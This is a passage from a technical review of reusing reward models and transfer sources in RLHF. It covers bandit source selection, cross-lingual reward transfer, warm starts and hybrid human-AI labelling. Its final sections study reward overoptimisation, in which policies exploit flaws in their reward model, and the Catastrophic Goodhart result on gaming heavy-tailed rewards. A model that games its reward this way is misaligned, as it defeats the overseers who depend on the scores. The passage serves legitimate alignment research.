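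The bandit's win rates of about 50 per cent against T5-large alone are more encouraging. Huang and colleagues identified T5-large as the best of the four sources by comparing the final policies that each source led to. That would be impractical for a real team, but the bandit did about as well without that information. By round 3 it had returned to ordinary online learning because the sources' win rates against the current model had kept falling.

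This fall probably occurred because each round of training used up some of the improvement that a source's ranking could provide, leaving the source and the annotator in less agreement about which of the improved model's summaries were best. The fall can't mean that the current model had come to write better summaries than the sources, since the sources only ranked its own output.

The experiment is a weak test of protection against bad sources, because even ROUGE, the worst source in the pool, seems not to have been misleading enough to do much damage. With IPO, TPO won 55.3 per cent of comparisons against the model trained without transfer but only 51.8 per cent against the model trained with ROUGE alone, which suggests that transfer from ROUGE was better than no transfer. With DPO the two baselines look about equal, and with XPO the ROUGE baseline looks slightly worse.

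It is also unclear how much of the gain depends on reusing an outside reward model. A policy trained with DPO defines an implicit reward, which could also rank the same 32 summaries. Comparing the results would separate the value of outside information from the value of choosing among more samples.

### Label savings

All the models in the table used the same number of labelled prompts, so the results compare quality for a fixed amount of labelling. Measuring how many labels TPO saves requires a different comparison, such as TPO after two rounds against ordinary training after three. A win rate of 54 per cent could correspond to a large or trivial saving, depending on how quickly ordinary training was still improving.

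The experiments used unusually many labels. A person comparing summaries two at a time would need about ten comparisons to find the best and worst of eight: four to split them into winners and losers, then three within each group. Labeling 30,000 prompts this way would take 300,000 comparisons, or $390,000 at Banerjee and colleagues' estimate of $1.30 each. A team with 769 comparisons could label about 77 prompts, too few for the bandit to rule out even one source with a win rate of 0.45.

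The simulated annotator was also perfectly consistent, since its scores decided each pair without randomness. The label count leaves out the human-written summaries that ROUGE and BERTScore need, although writing a summary takes a person longer than choosing between two. T5-large, the best source, did not need these summaries, so they don't explain its success.

The same reward model labelled the training data and determined the win rates, with no human evaluation. If T5-small had learned to exploit the reward model's quirks (overoptimisation), this would have appeared as an improvement in the win rates. Huang and colleagues left tests on much larger models to future work because of limited resources.

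### Choosing among reward models without a human target

*LASeR* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) used a similar bandit for a different purpose, on a model a hundred times larger than T5-small. It trained Llama-3-8B with four existing reward models of seven billion parameters each. For every batch of prompts, the bandit picked one reward model, and that model's scores decided which responses counted as better. There were no human labels to check the scores against.

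Without human labels, Nguyen and colleagues used the training loss to measure a reward model's usefulness. A low loss after a batch meant that Llama had learned to tell the preferred responses from the rejected ones, and it made the bandit more likely to pick the same reward model for similar prompts. The bandit compared prompts using Llama's internal representations of them.

Using a bandit to choose among four reward models gave an average accuracy of 76.3 per cent on three reasoning benchmarks. Training with the reward model that ranked highest on a public leaderboard gave 74.9 per cent, picking one at random for each batch gave 74.7, and averaging the scores of all four gave 73.7. The benchmarks have known correct answers, so these results don't depend on a judge. On open-ended instructions, with GPT-4o as the judge, the bandit-trained model won 56 per cent of comparisons with the model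 trained with the single best reward model, and 73 per cent with the one trained on averaged scores.

Averaging may have done badly because the reward models disagreed. On one reasoning benchmark, Nguyen and colleagues measured an agreement of 0.77 between the two strongest reward models, but only 0.43 between one of them and the weakest. Using one reward model at a time also took half the training time of averaging, since only one had to score each batch.

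The results show that switching between decent reward models can beat using just one. They are less reassuring about bad reward models, because a low training loss doesn't mean that a reward model is right. A reward model that always prefers the shorter answer produces pairs that are very easy to learn from, so the bandit would favour it. Nguyen and colleagues chose four strong performers from the leaderboard, and they note that a pool of weak or biased models could make the results worse. A win rate based on human labels would reveal the bias towards short answers, unless the people labelling also preferred them.

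Their idea of choosing a source for each type of prompt is still worth adopting, and Huang and colleagues mention transfer that varies by prompt as a possible extension. ROUGE, for example, might work well for news reports but poorly for opinion columns. But win rates would have to be estimated separately for each type. With five types of prompt and four sources whose win rates are all 0.50, rejecting every source for every type would take about 8,000 prompts, compared with 1,600 if the prompts weren't divided by type.

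### Exploration without a source

A team can also save labels without reusing an existing reward model, by asking for more informative comparisons. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* by adding an exploration bonus to DPO. They represent each pair of responses by the difference between the model's internal representations of the two. The bonus is larger when earlier comparisons have rarely covered similar differences.

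With Llama-3-8B and a reward model as the annotator, ordinary DPO reached win rates of 62.4, 66.6 and 72.5 per cent after one, two and three rounds. With the bonus, the win rates were 62.6, 68.9 and 74.1 per cent. The win rates are on the same scale in every round, so interpolating between rounds gives a rough estimate of the labels saved. The method with the bonus reached 72.5 per cent after about 2.7 rounds, which saved around 10 per cent of the labels. On a broader set of prompts, the same calculation gives 16 per cent. Both estimates are very uncertain because the reported error on each win rate is about half a percentage point.

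In theory, TPO always compares a response with one from the reference policy. In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues paired responses from the previous round's policy with responses from the reference policy. The average reward after three rounds was −2.63, compared with 0.21 when the current policy generated both responses. As the policy improves, the reference policy's responses become easy to beat, so further wins against them provide little information. The practical version of TPO avoids this problem because the current model generates all eight summaries.

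Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind report a much larger saving in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. They trained a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model on up to 200,000 prompts covering writing, coding, mathematics and other subjects. Their simulated annotator was a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices. It sampled its choices from the Bradley-Terry probabilities, so it sometimes chose the response with the lower score, unlike the annotator in the XSum experiment.

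The learner updates its reward model and policy after every 64 choices. It estimates its uncertainty with 100 small networks attached to the reward model, each with different random starting weights. For each prompt, the policy generates 16 responses, and the annotator sees the pair on which the networks disagree most about which response would win. In one example, the prompt asks whether a comment about drinking water is positive or negative. The least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

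Asghari and colleagues also had to fix a common failure in which online training improves for a while and then collapses. Their policy update raises the probability of a response if its predicted chance of winning is above one half and lowers it if that chance is below one half. Adding a small positive number, which they call an affirmative nudge, to the update signal prevented the collapse without a lower learning rate.

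With fewer than 20,000 choices, the complete method matched the win rate of offline RLHF trained on 200,000. At $1.30 per choice, that would save at least $234,000. This more than tenfold gain was measured, but against a learner that collects all its data from the starting policy, so only part of it comes from choosing informative pairs. The rest comes from online training and the nudge. The simulated annotator that made the choices also evaluated the results, as in the XSum experiment. The paper deliberately leaves out details needed to reproduce the work, so independent checks will be difficult.

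The abstract also mentions a gain of 1,000 times, and this figure is a projection. Asghari and colleagues fitted the curve

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 · (n/a)^(−b)

to each method's win rate after n choices, with a and b as free parameters. They then extended the curves until the efficient method had a million labels and offline RLHF had a billion, which is 5,000 times more offline data than they tested.

Small errors in the fit greatly change the estimated gain when extrapolating this far. If the efficient method's 20,000 labels match 200,000 offline labels and its million labels match a billion, its exponent b must be about 2.2 times the offline one. With a ratio of 1.8, the same extrapolation gives a gain of about 230 times, and with 1.5, about 70 times.

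### Adding a source to an efficient learner

Asghari and colleagues do not reuse an existing reward model. Their reward model starts from the same network as the policy, with a randomly initialised output layer. A source reward model would probably be a better starting point, but an efficient learner might soon catch up without one. Suppose a source gives the same head start as 5,000 comparisons collected in the ordinary way. If well-chosen comparisons are ten times as informative from the beginning, about 500 of them would give the same head start.

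The XSum results may also overstate how much transfer would help a better learner. DPO, IPO and XPO all train the policy directly, without a separate reward model, and Asghari and colleagues found that the methods of this type that they tried were not competitive with their own. XPO, the only one of the three that encourages exploration, gained least from transfer. This fits the idea that exploration and transfer provide some of the same benefit, although the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

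Some evidence suggests that prior information and careful exploration can work together. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) studies how to supplement old preference data with new online comparisons under a limited budget. It reports that adding the old data consistently reduced simple regret, the gap between the final policy and the optimal one. However, the old comparisons are real preference data, and a reused reward model may be wrong in ways that they are not.

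A source would be most useful where exploration is weakest. The learner can use its uncertainty estimates only to select from the 16 responses the policy writes, and 97 per cent of prompts will have no very good response among their 16 if the policy writes one only once in 500 tries. A source policy that writes such responses more often could supply some of the candidates, and the learner would still choose which pair to send to the annotator. A bad source would do limited damage, since the policy's own responses would remain available.

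Using the source's scores as the starting point of the reward model is riskier. If the source scores one response six points above another, and the networks' estimates of that gap vary by a point in either direction, their predicted win probabilities range only from 99.3 to 99.9 per cent. The learner then measures almost no disagreement and doesn't request feedback on the pair, even if the source ranks it wrongly. For two responses that the source scores equally, the same variation gives a range from 27 to 73 per cent. A team could reduce this problem by shrinking the source's scores at the start, so that the learner is more likely to request the comparisons that would correct the source's large errors.

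The direct test would be to train the same model four ways, with and without a source and with and without active selection of pairs, and plot quality against the number of labels for each. If the source's advantage disappears within the first few hundred labels with active selection, the source matters only to teams with very small labeling budgets. Neither Huang and colleagues nor Asghari and colleagues ran this test.

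## Experiments with real human preferences

A simulated annotator costs almost nothing, but it may have the same quirks as the reward models under test. Several studies instead use human choices to train a reward model, or human judges to assess the result. In the studies described here, the source replaces human labels, provides the starting weights for a new model, or labels most of the data while people label the rest. None of them uses a source as TPO does, to propose responses that people then compare.

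### Replacing human labels entirely

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), the historical baseline for fully replacing human labels with AI labels, Lee and colleagues found the two about equally good. Liu and colleagues (2026) still accept this result for tasks such as summarisation and dialogue. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) goes slightly further, citing human evaluations in which AI feedback gave comparable or superior results.

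Lee and colleagues found that the AI labeller didn't need to be stronger than the policy. They improved on a model trained only on demonstrations even when the labeller was the same size as the policy, or was the checkpoint from which training started, which any team already has. They did better than their standard method by asking the labeller for scores directly during training, without fitting a reward model to its preferences.

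As in the XSum experiment, the results don't show how many human labels the AI labels saved. If a tenth of the human data would have produced an equally good policy, the AI labels saved only that tenth. Training on several amounts of human data would answer the question, but few of the studies below did this.

### Reward models from another language

A reward model for another language is also a replacement, but one trained on human judgements. Reusing one is attractive because new judgements are expensive to collect. More than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions contributed to *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public dataset that includes multilingual conversations. Three to five people judged each sample. The project kept the three judgements that agreed best, and discarded the sample if even those differed widely. At $1.30 per judgement, one usable comparison would cost at least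 $3.90.

*Reuse Your Rewards* tests whether a team can skip collecting preference data in the policy's own language. The researchers used no such data, so a reward model trained on preferences in another language supplied the entire reward.

The summarisation experiments used six languages and mT5-XL, a multilingual model with 3.7 billion parameters. Each reward model was trained on 7,679 to 14,031 human ratings of individual summaries. The open-ended dialogue experiments used English, Spanish and Russian and a small version of Google's PaLM 2. The experiments either trained the policy with reinforcement learning (RL) or left it unchanged and used best-of-64 sampling. RL had little effect on dialogue, so the dialogue results come mainly from best-of-64.

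Native or advanced speakers then compared the aligned model's responses with those of the same model before alignment. Because of the cost, they judged only English and Spanish outputs, with 250 instances per language pair for RL and 100 for best-of-N. The table gives the percentage win rates for RL on summarisation.

| Language of the reward model | English summaries | Spanish summaries |
|---|---|---|
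| English | 61.4 | 65.9 |
| Spanish | 58.7 | 62.7 |
| German | 64.4 | 64.2 |
| Russian | 61.9 | 60.6 |
| Turkish | 63.3 | 64.9 |
| Vietnamese | 66.2 | 64.7 |

Every reward model helped, whatever its language. With best-of-N, the win rates judged by humans for summarisation ranged from 51.9 to 69.0 per cent. In dialogue, the Spanish reward model had a win rate of 71.4 per cent on English conversations, compared with 67.6 per cent for the English one. On Spanish conversations, the Spanish reward model had a win rate of 56.4 per cent and the English one 52.0 per cent.

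The English reward model thus did at least as well on Spanish summaries as one trained on 8,741 Spanish ratings. That suggests a large saving in ratings, but the researchers didn't train the Spanish reward model on smaller samples. If 1,000 ratings would have been enough to reach 62.7 per cent, the English model saved only about 1,000.

Direct transfer also had a slightly higher win rate than automatically translating the source-language ratings and training a new reward model on them. Averaged over all 30 pairs of different languages, with best-of-64, the win rates were 58.8 per cent for direct transfer and 57.5 for translation. PaLM-2-L, a larger version of PaLM 2, judged this comparison, so human raters have not confirmed the 1.3-point difference. Direct transfer is more practical regardless, because one reward model can serve every target language.

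Reward transfer does not remove the need for demonstrations in the target language. When the researchers used translated English demonstrations instead, RL with the English reward model still gave win rates above 50 per cent in four languages, as judged by PaLM-2-L. But in German the win rate dropped from 55.9 to 28.8 per cent. The researchers attribute such drops to training settings that they hadn't tuned for each language pair.

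### Is a foreign reward model better than a native one?

In the table above, eight of the ten foreign reward models have a higher win rate than the native one. The researchers explain such cases as a form of regularisation. Suppose a Spanish reward model overrates summaries that contain a particular Spanish word. A policy writing Spanish can learn to insert that word everywhere, but a policy writing English would rarely produce it, so it can't exploit the error.

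They offer three pieces of evidence. Foreign reward models beat native ones less often when the native reward model is also the judge, as expected if training on the native reward model exploits its errors. Reward models trained on translated data, which share the policy's language, did slightly worse than direct transfer. Finally, a model that only counts words explained 65 per cent of the variation in a reward model's scores when the reward model scored text in its own language, compared with 63 per cent otherwise.

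None of this evidence is strong. A policy trained on a judge's scores will tend to do well with that judge, whether or not the judge's errors have anything to do with language. The researchers acknowledge that translation mistakes could explain the second result, and the difference in the third is two percentage points. They also looked for overoptimisation by comparing win rates with each policy's KL divergence from its starting point, and found no sign of it. If the native policies weren't exploiting their reward models, a foreign reward model had little exploitation to prevent.

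There may be no effect to explain. With 250 judgements, a win rate near 62 per cent has a margin of error of about six points, and the largest lead of a foreign reward model over the native one in the table is 4.8 points. The ten comparisons also share only two native baselines, so one baseline that scored low by chance would make several foreign reward models look better.

Averaging over all six languages gives a fairer test, because each language counts equally as source and as target. By this report's own calculation, best-of-64 with PaLM-2-L as the judge averages 58.7 per cent for native reward models and 58.8 for foreign ones. With GPT-4 as the judge, native and foreign models average 58.6 and 58.4 for best-of-64, and 59.0 and 58.4 for RL. On average, a foreign reward model is about as good as a native one, which is still useful for a team that has no native one.

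English is a better source language for reward models than most. In the best-of-64 results judged by PaLM-2-L, the English reward model beat the target language's own model in all five other languages, by 5.4 points on average. It was also trained on 60 per cent more ratings than any other, and the researchers suggest that English annotation may be of higher quality. Its advantage therefore seems more likely to come from better training data than from being trained in a different language.

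### Predicting which sources transfer

A reward model's accuracy on existing ratings in the target language may be a poor guide for a team choosing among candidate languages before spending money on training. In *Reuse Your Rewards*, the ranking by accuracy had almost no relation to the ranking by final win rate, with a correlation of 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1. The Vietnamese reward model was only 3.4 points more accurate on Vietnamese ratings than always giving the most common answer, yet it had the highest human win rate on English summaries.

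Similarity between languages did not predict transfer any better. Of 123 grammar and sound features, four seemed to predict it before the researchers corrected for the number of tests, but chance alone would produce about six. The amount of pretraining text and the number of ratings did not match the ranking either.

A reward model that worked well for one target language usually worked well for others, particularly with best-of-64. A reward model trained on pooled German and English ratings performed about as well as the one trained on English alone, which was the better of the two single-language models. If this holds more widely, a team could pool its sources instead of working out which one is best, but the test covered only one pair of source languages.

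*Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment* gives a reason to check the kind of task as well as the language. It compares English reward models with others trained on machine translations of the same 86,000 synthetic comparisons. The English models scored 2.6 to 6.0 points higher on average on a translated benchmark. In Chinese, however, they scored 17 to 27 points higher on reasoning but 11 to 14 points lower on chat. One English model was right on only 54.7 per cent of the Chinese chat comparisons, barely better than guessing, so the average would have misled a team building a Chinese chatbot.

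The comparison also favours English, because the English reward models learned from the original text while the others learned from translations. In a further test, policies trained with the English reward models did better than those trained with target-language reward models in three languages and tied with them in Chinese. A language model judged those results, and the study did not measure how many native human labels would have been needed to match the English reward models.

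Newer methods continue to use substitutes for preference data in the target language. *Language Chain in Alignment* (2026) uses the preferences a model already has in English to train it to rank responses in another language. *CroCo* (2026) trains multilingual models on their own responses, guided by a reward model's preferences. According to its ethics statement, the same procedure could align a model with any reward signal, including a harmful one. With either method, a team can discover that speakers of the target language disagree with the source preferences only by collecting some of those speakers' judgements.

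### Starting from an existing reward model

A warm start keeps those judgements because the team borrows only the source's weights and trains them further on its own human labels. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) studied this as "preference model pre-training" in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, aiming to reduce the number of human comparisons needed. The source data came from public forums such as Stack Exchange, where users vote answers up or down, so two answers to one question already form a comparison. The method improved sample efficiency, but only in tests with about 5,000 human comparisons and evaluation data of the same kind.

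Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) repeated the idea in *WorldPM* with 15 million comparisons from Stack Exchange and models of up to 72 billion parameters. They then trained each model further on three preference datasets of very different sizes, with and without the warm start. One test measures how often a reward model predicts the votes of real users on Chatbot Arena. The results below are percentages, adjusted for length and formatting.

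| Further training data | 7B, ordinary start | 7B, warm start | 72B, ordinary start | 72B, warm start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, 7,000 comparisons | 63.3 | 64.9 | 64.8 | 66.7 |
| UltraFeedback, 100,000 | 63.2 | 63.9 | 65.1 | 66.9 |
| RLHFlow, 800,000 | 66.2 | 66.8 | 68.1 | 68.9 |

The warm start helped every time, by 0.6 to 1.9 points. For both model sizes, the gain was largest with 7,000 comparisons and smallest with 800,000, as one would expect if the new labels gradually make the old ones redundant.

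This table does not reliably show how many labels a warm start saves. The larger model does better with a warm start and 7,000 comparisons than with an ordinary start and 100,000, a difference of more than 90,000. But the datasets differ in quality as well as size, and the smaller model gained nothing from the larger dataset even with an ordinary start. The ratings in UltraFeedback also come from GPT-4 instead of people. A proper measurement would train on increasing shares of one human dataset.

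Gains were much larger on tests with definite answers. With 7,000 comparisons, the smaller model's accuracy at rejecting well-written but wrong or irrelevant responses rose from 78.9 to 86.6 per cent. More forum data kept improving performance on such tests but not on tests of taste.

Wang and colleagues suspect that length is part of the reason. Early in training on forum votes, the model was right 82 per cent of the time when the longer answer had won, but only 57 per cent when the shorter one had. Its accuracy in the second case rose steadily with more data, so it came to rely less on length. Chatbot Arena voters tend to like long, formatted answers, so a reward model that has stopped favouring them will predict those votes less well. The adjustment in the table removes this conflict, but a team whose readers prefer longer answers would have to teach the model that preference again.

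The subject of the source data mattered surprisingly little. Before any further training, a reward model trained only on the mathematics board of Stack Exchange predicted Chatbot Arena votes 62.9 per cent of the time, compared with 62.8 per cent for a model trained on the whole site and 55.1 per cent for one trained on Reddit. As with languages, a source's apparent similarity to the new task was a poor predictor of its usefulness.

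### Warm starts across languages

*Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment* (Lin, Son and colleagues, 2026) combines a warm start with transfer between languages, and does vary the amount of target-language data. A reward model judged the results, so the experiment doesn't directly measure human readers' judgments, but it comes closer than the others in this group to measuring how many labels are saved.

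Their method looks for starting weights that adapt quickly. For each of several languages, it takes one training step on a batch of preferences, then measures the error on a fresh batch. It adjusts the starting weights to reduce that error. A simpler warm start, used for comparison, pools the same languages and skips the adaptation step. Both approaches can work on a reward model or, through DPO, directly on the policy.

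With only 100 preference pairs in the target language, the method improved win rates by up to 33.4 per cent over ordinary training. With more data, the gains depended heavily on the model. With the method, a Gemma model with 270 million parameters reached a win rate of 66.6 per cent after DPO on 4,000 French pairs, while ordinary DPO on 40,000 pairs reached only 54.0 per cent. The method also beat ordinary DPO with a tenth of the pairs in Catalan and Romanian, so it appears to save more than 90 per cent of the labels. However, ordinary DPO in French did slightly worse with 40,000 pairs than with 4,000, so a shortage of labels was probably not the small model's main problem.

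The larger model, BLOOM with 7.1 billion parameters, gives a more believable estimate. If we interpolate between its results on a logarithmic scale, ordinary DPO would need about 31,000 pairs in Catalan, 32,000 in Romanian and only 9,400 in French to match what the new method achieved with 8,000. The saving therefore ranges from about 15 to 75 per cent, and the published table has no error bars.

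The simpler pooled start often did nearly as well as the new method. For Gemma with 4,000 pairs, it came within 2.5 points in all three languages. For BLOOM with 40,000 pairs, it beat the new method in every language. But with 8,000 French pairs, its win rate was 56.9 per cent, eight points below training on the French pairs alone, which is a clear case of negative transfer.

Lin and colleagues also aligned a French model using three groups of source languages. One group consisted of Romance languages, and the other two included languages as distant as Vietnamese, Hindi and Malayalam. The win rates overlapped within their standard errors, which agrees with *Reuse Your Rewards*, which found that linguistic similarity did not predict transfer.

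### Sending only some comparisons to people

When an AI judge supplies most of the labels, human labels can serve as examples for it. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), several language models label comparisons using almost the same written guideline as the human annotators, along with up to eight labelled examples retrieved from a trusted set. One label in that set can therefore inform how the models judge many new pairs.

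Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, use human labels to correct the AI judge's mistakes. Their method works on a fixed set of response pairs:

1. GPT-4o labels every pair, following a short description of the task.
2. The team trains a reward model on these labels and ranks the pairs by how strongly it agrees with each label.
3. Where the reward model strongly disagrees, the method reverses the label automatically. People label the next pairs in the ranking, where the reward model disagrees less clearly or sees little difference.
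4. A new reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated four times, and on the AI labels that the old one supported most clearly. Many doubtful pairs are left out, and the process starts again.

The researchers tested the method on 161,000 dialogue comparisons and 93,000 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. To reduce human labelling further, they ran it on a random quarter of the data, then used the final reward model to label all the data. People labelled about 9,700 dialogue comparisons (6 per cent) and 6,500 summary comparisons (7 per cent).

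On held-out comparisons, GPT-4o chose the right response 74.7 per cent of the time for dialogue and 78.8 per cent for summaries. The corrected reward models reached 89.6 and 88.0 per cent. The researchers then used DPO to train a three-billion-parameter policy on each set of labels, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared each policy's responses with those of the same model before DPO. The win rates are in per cent.

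| Labels used for DPO | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2 | 59.2 |
| GPT-4o plus randomly chosen human labels | 52.5 | 59.8 |
| RLTHF, with the same number of human labels | 58.1 | 62.3 |
| All human labels, after cleaning | 55.7 | 60.2 |
| All human labels, as collected | 51.0 | 59.4 |

This experiment directly measures how many labels were saved. Using about a fifteenth of the human labels gave a better policy than using all of them.

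The cleaning makes that figure hard to trust. Xu and colleagues thought many of the original human labels were mistakes, so they trained a reward model on the full human dataset and reversed every label it disagreed with. This changed 25 per cent of the dialogue labels and 20 per cent of the summary labels. The experiment used the resulting labels as its "human" answers. Each of the 9,700 dialogue labels contains information from all 161,000, which a team that buys only 9,700 would not have. Real annotators would also make the mistakes that the cleaning removed, and the method sends them the hardest pairs. Xu and colleagues expect people with fewer pairs to label to make fewer errors, but they didn't test this with new annotators.

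The comparison with random selection has another weakness, because the random human labels went into the data without repetition or filtering. Those two steps made a large difference in a separate test on dialogue, which used the weaker GPT-4o mini as the AI judge. Accuracy was 75.7 per cent after five rounds without human labels, 75.8 with targeted human labels but neither step, and 87.7 with targeted labels and both steps. Random labels might also have helped much more with repetition and filtering, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from choosing the right pairs.

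The selection rule is also better at finding inconsistent errors than consistent ones. If GPT-4o labels the longer summary as better nearly every time, the reward model will learn this pattern and agree strongly with the labels. Those pairs then rank among the safest, so people rarely see them. Xu and colleagues do have people check some of the safest pairs, but these make up less than 0.1 per cent of the data, or at most 161 pairs for dialogue. This check would show if GPT-4o had misunderstood the task, but it could easily miss a bias of five points.

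A team also can't measure such a bias afterwards from the targeted labels, because it picked those pairs as ones the judge was likely to get wrong. The statistical corrections described earlier need a random sample, which the team would have to set aside before it starts targeting.

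## Evidence of harm from borrowed rewards

A flawed reward model does the most damage when the policy trains on its output, because the training score keeps rising despite the flaw. Most experiments on harm study this kind of training, and nearly all of them use a large reward model in place of human raters.

### Overoptimisation

A policy trained against an imperfect reward usually improves for a while and then gets worse, even as its score under that reward keeps rising. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this decline, called overoptimisation, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as a simulated annotator and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of its comparisons. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

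Two simple curves fitted the gold scores. With d as the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one, they are

- **best-of-N sampling:** d · (α − β · d)
- **reinforcement learning:** d · (α − β · log d)

Here α and β are fitted constants. α describes the early gains, and β, which is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty, describes how fast the proxy's errors cancel them. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N curve using values of N up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

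For reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for every proxy, while β fell as the proxies grew. A small change in β can shift the peak gold score considerably. If α is 1 and β is 0.4 (invented values), the gold score peaks at 1.8, at a KL divergence of 20. If β is 0.3, it peaks at 3.1, at a divergence of 106. A larger reward model therefore allows more optimisation before the policy deteriorates. Policy size mattered much less, and policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence.

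Random error in the reward model cannot explain the decline in true quality by itself. If the model's score is true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, selecting high scores favors noise and quality equally. Only half of the apparent gain is then real, but true quality never falls. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to responses unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, a reward model may continue to reward length even when answers have become far too long. A borrowed reward model is especially prone to this problem because its training data came from a different task.

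Proxy reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, whatever their size. The team with 769 comparisons would be well below that threshold, which makes an existing reward model tempting. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) notes that training a larger reward model is not always feasible, because it requires an extensively pretrained language model. A borrowed model can be larger and trained on more data, but that data reflects other people's preferences.

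Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the best achievable true reward depends on the number of comparisons. In their model, each response has an independent, normally distributed reward. The gain over the initial policy is then at most of order

√min(K, log(pM))

where K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. They tested the dependence on M with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The square root of log M explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in peak reward for their smallest proxy. Plain log M did almost as well, at 99.0 per cent, but a straight line in M explained only 57 per cent.

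More comparisons therefore bring steeply diminishing returns. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √log M by only about 40 per cent. The formula also implies that a team should optimise more when it has more data. The KL divergence of best-of-N sampling is about log N − 1, so a team that doubles its comparisons can roughly double N.

For a borrowed reward model, p may matter as much as M. Aouad and colleagues describe p as a stylised measure of how well preference data generalises across prompts. Under the formula, 100,000 comparisons with p = 0.01 support no more optimisation than 1,000 with p = 1, so a reward model trained on a large forum dataset could tolerate very little optimisation on news summaries. The experiments used best-of-N and a reweighting of sampled responses, without training a policy, so they don't show how well the rule works in a full RLHF run.

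Methods without a separate reward model also overoptimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning curve to methods in the DPO family, measuring quality by win rates judged by GPT-4. The curve's error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but about the same as that of a quadratic in the square root of the divergence. Fixing one known bias doesn't guarantee protection against others. Correcting for length during training, for example, changed the trade-off between win rate and divergence but did not reduce overoptimisation, and may have made it worse.

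### Refreshing the reward model between rounds

Online RLHF helps protect against this harm because each round provides new judgements of the responses the policy currently writes. Gao and colleagues estimated from their curve that dividing the optimisation into k rounds raises the final gold score by β · d · log k, assuming α and β stay the same and the distances d add up over the rounds. In units of β · d, a second round adds 0.69, a third 0.41 and a fourth 0.29.

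*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* tested repeated rounds directly by putting a policy with 410 million parameters through four of them. In each round, a gold reward model labelled responses to 1,000 instructions. This model was a hundred times larger than the smallest proxy reward model. The researchers varied what they carried over from earlier rounds: the comparisons, the reward models or the policy.

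Training the reward model on the pooled comparisons from all rounds helped most, giving higher gold scores than training it on the latest 1,000 comparisons or on a sample of 1,000 from all rounds. After one round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. After four rounds, it stayed positive at divergences that large with all three methods, provided the policy restarted from the reference policy each round. Improvement slowed after the third round, consistent with the logarithm in Gao and colleagues' estimate, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

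Pooling needs no extra labels, only more computation to train the reward model, so it is an easy choice for a team whose main expense is human judgement.

Carrying over old reward models worked less well than pooling the data. This is the closest test of reward reuse within a single task, because an earlier round's reward model is an existing, imperfect scorer. With proxies of 70 million parameters, averaging the scores or the weights of all reward models so far was no better overall than using the latest one alone. With 160 million parameters, averaging the scores or taking the lowest of them came close to pooled data by the fourth round. A team that can keep either the comparisons or the reward model trained on them is better off keeping the comparisons. Teams that borrow a reward model often don't have this option, because the model often comes without its training data.

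Carrying over the policy was the riskiest choice. Policies that continued from the previous round could not recover from early overoptimisation, and their average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting from a point between the previous round's initial and final weights gave steady improvement on average, but runs that had overoptimised badly still did not recover. Restarting from the reference policy was the most reliable method.

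This matters for transfer because a source has the most influence early, when there are few human labels. If its score is part of the reward in the first round and training goes wrong, better labels in later rounds may not repair the policy, though the team can still restart from the reference policy with all the human comparisons collected so far. The models in this experiment were very small and the KL penalty was very weak (0.0001), so the damage may be less severe in more carefully regularised training.

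Because a frozen source reward model is never refreshed, its errors in the fourth round are the same as in the first, and the policy has been optimized against them for longer. The team can fit a correction to the source from human comparisons, as described earlier, and update that correction in each round.

### Errors that the KL penalty cannot contain

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty worked only as early stopping. For a given divergence from the initial policy, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty. They warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings, but it suggests that a penalty limits how far the policy moves from its starting point without steering it towards better responses.

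In theory, the KL penalty can fail even to limit the damage. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves this for reward errors with a *heavy tail*, meaning that the probability of an error larger than t falls more slowly than any decaying exponential in t. With such errors, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy, yet produce responses no better than the reference policy's.

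The proof constructs a policy that nearly always behaves like the reference policy but occasionally writes a response with a very high score. Suppose the reference policy writes a response scoring above t with probability 1/t³. A response above 1,000 then appears once in a billion attempts. Raising its probability to 1 per cent adds at least 10 points to the average score, at a KL divergence of only 0.15. Writing a response above a million once in 100,000 attempts also adds at least 10 points, at a divergence of 0.0003. Stronger regularisation does not help, because the policy can always get the same gain at a smaller divergence by writing more extreme responses less often.

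If scores instead follow a standard normal distribution, a score above 1,000 is so improbable that raising its probability to 1 per cent requires a divergence of about 5,000. The penalty then easily outweighs the 10 extra points.

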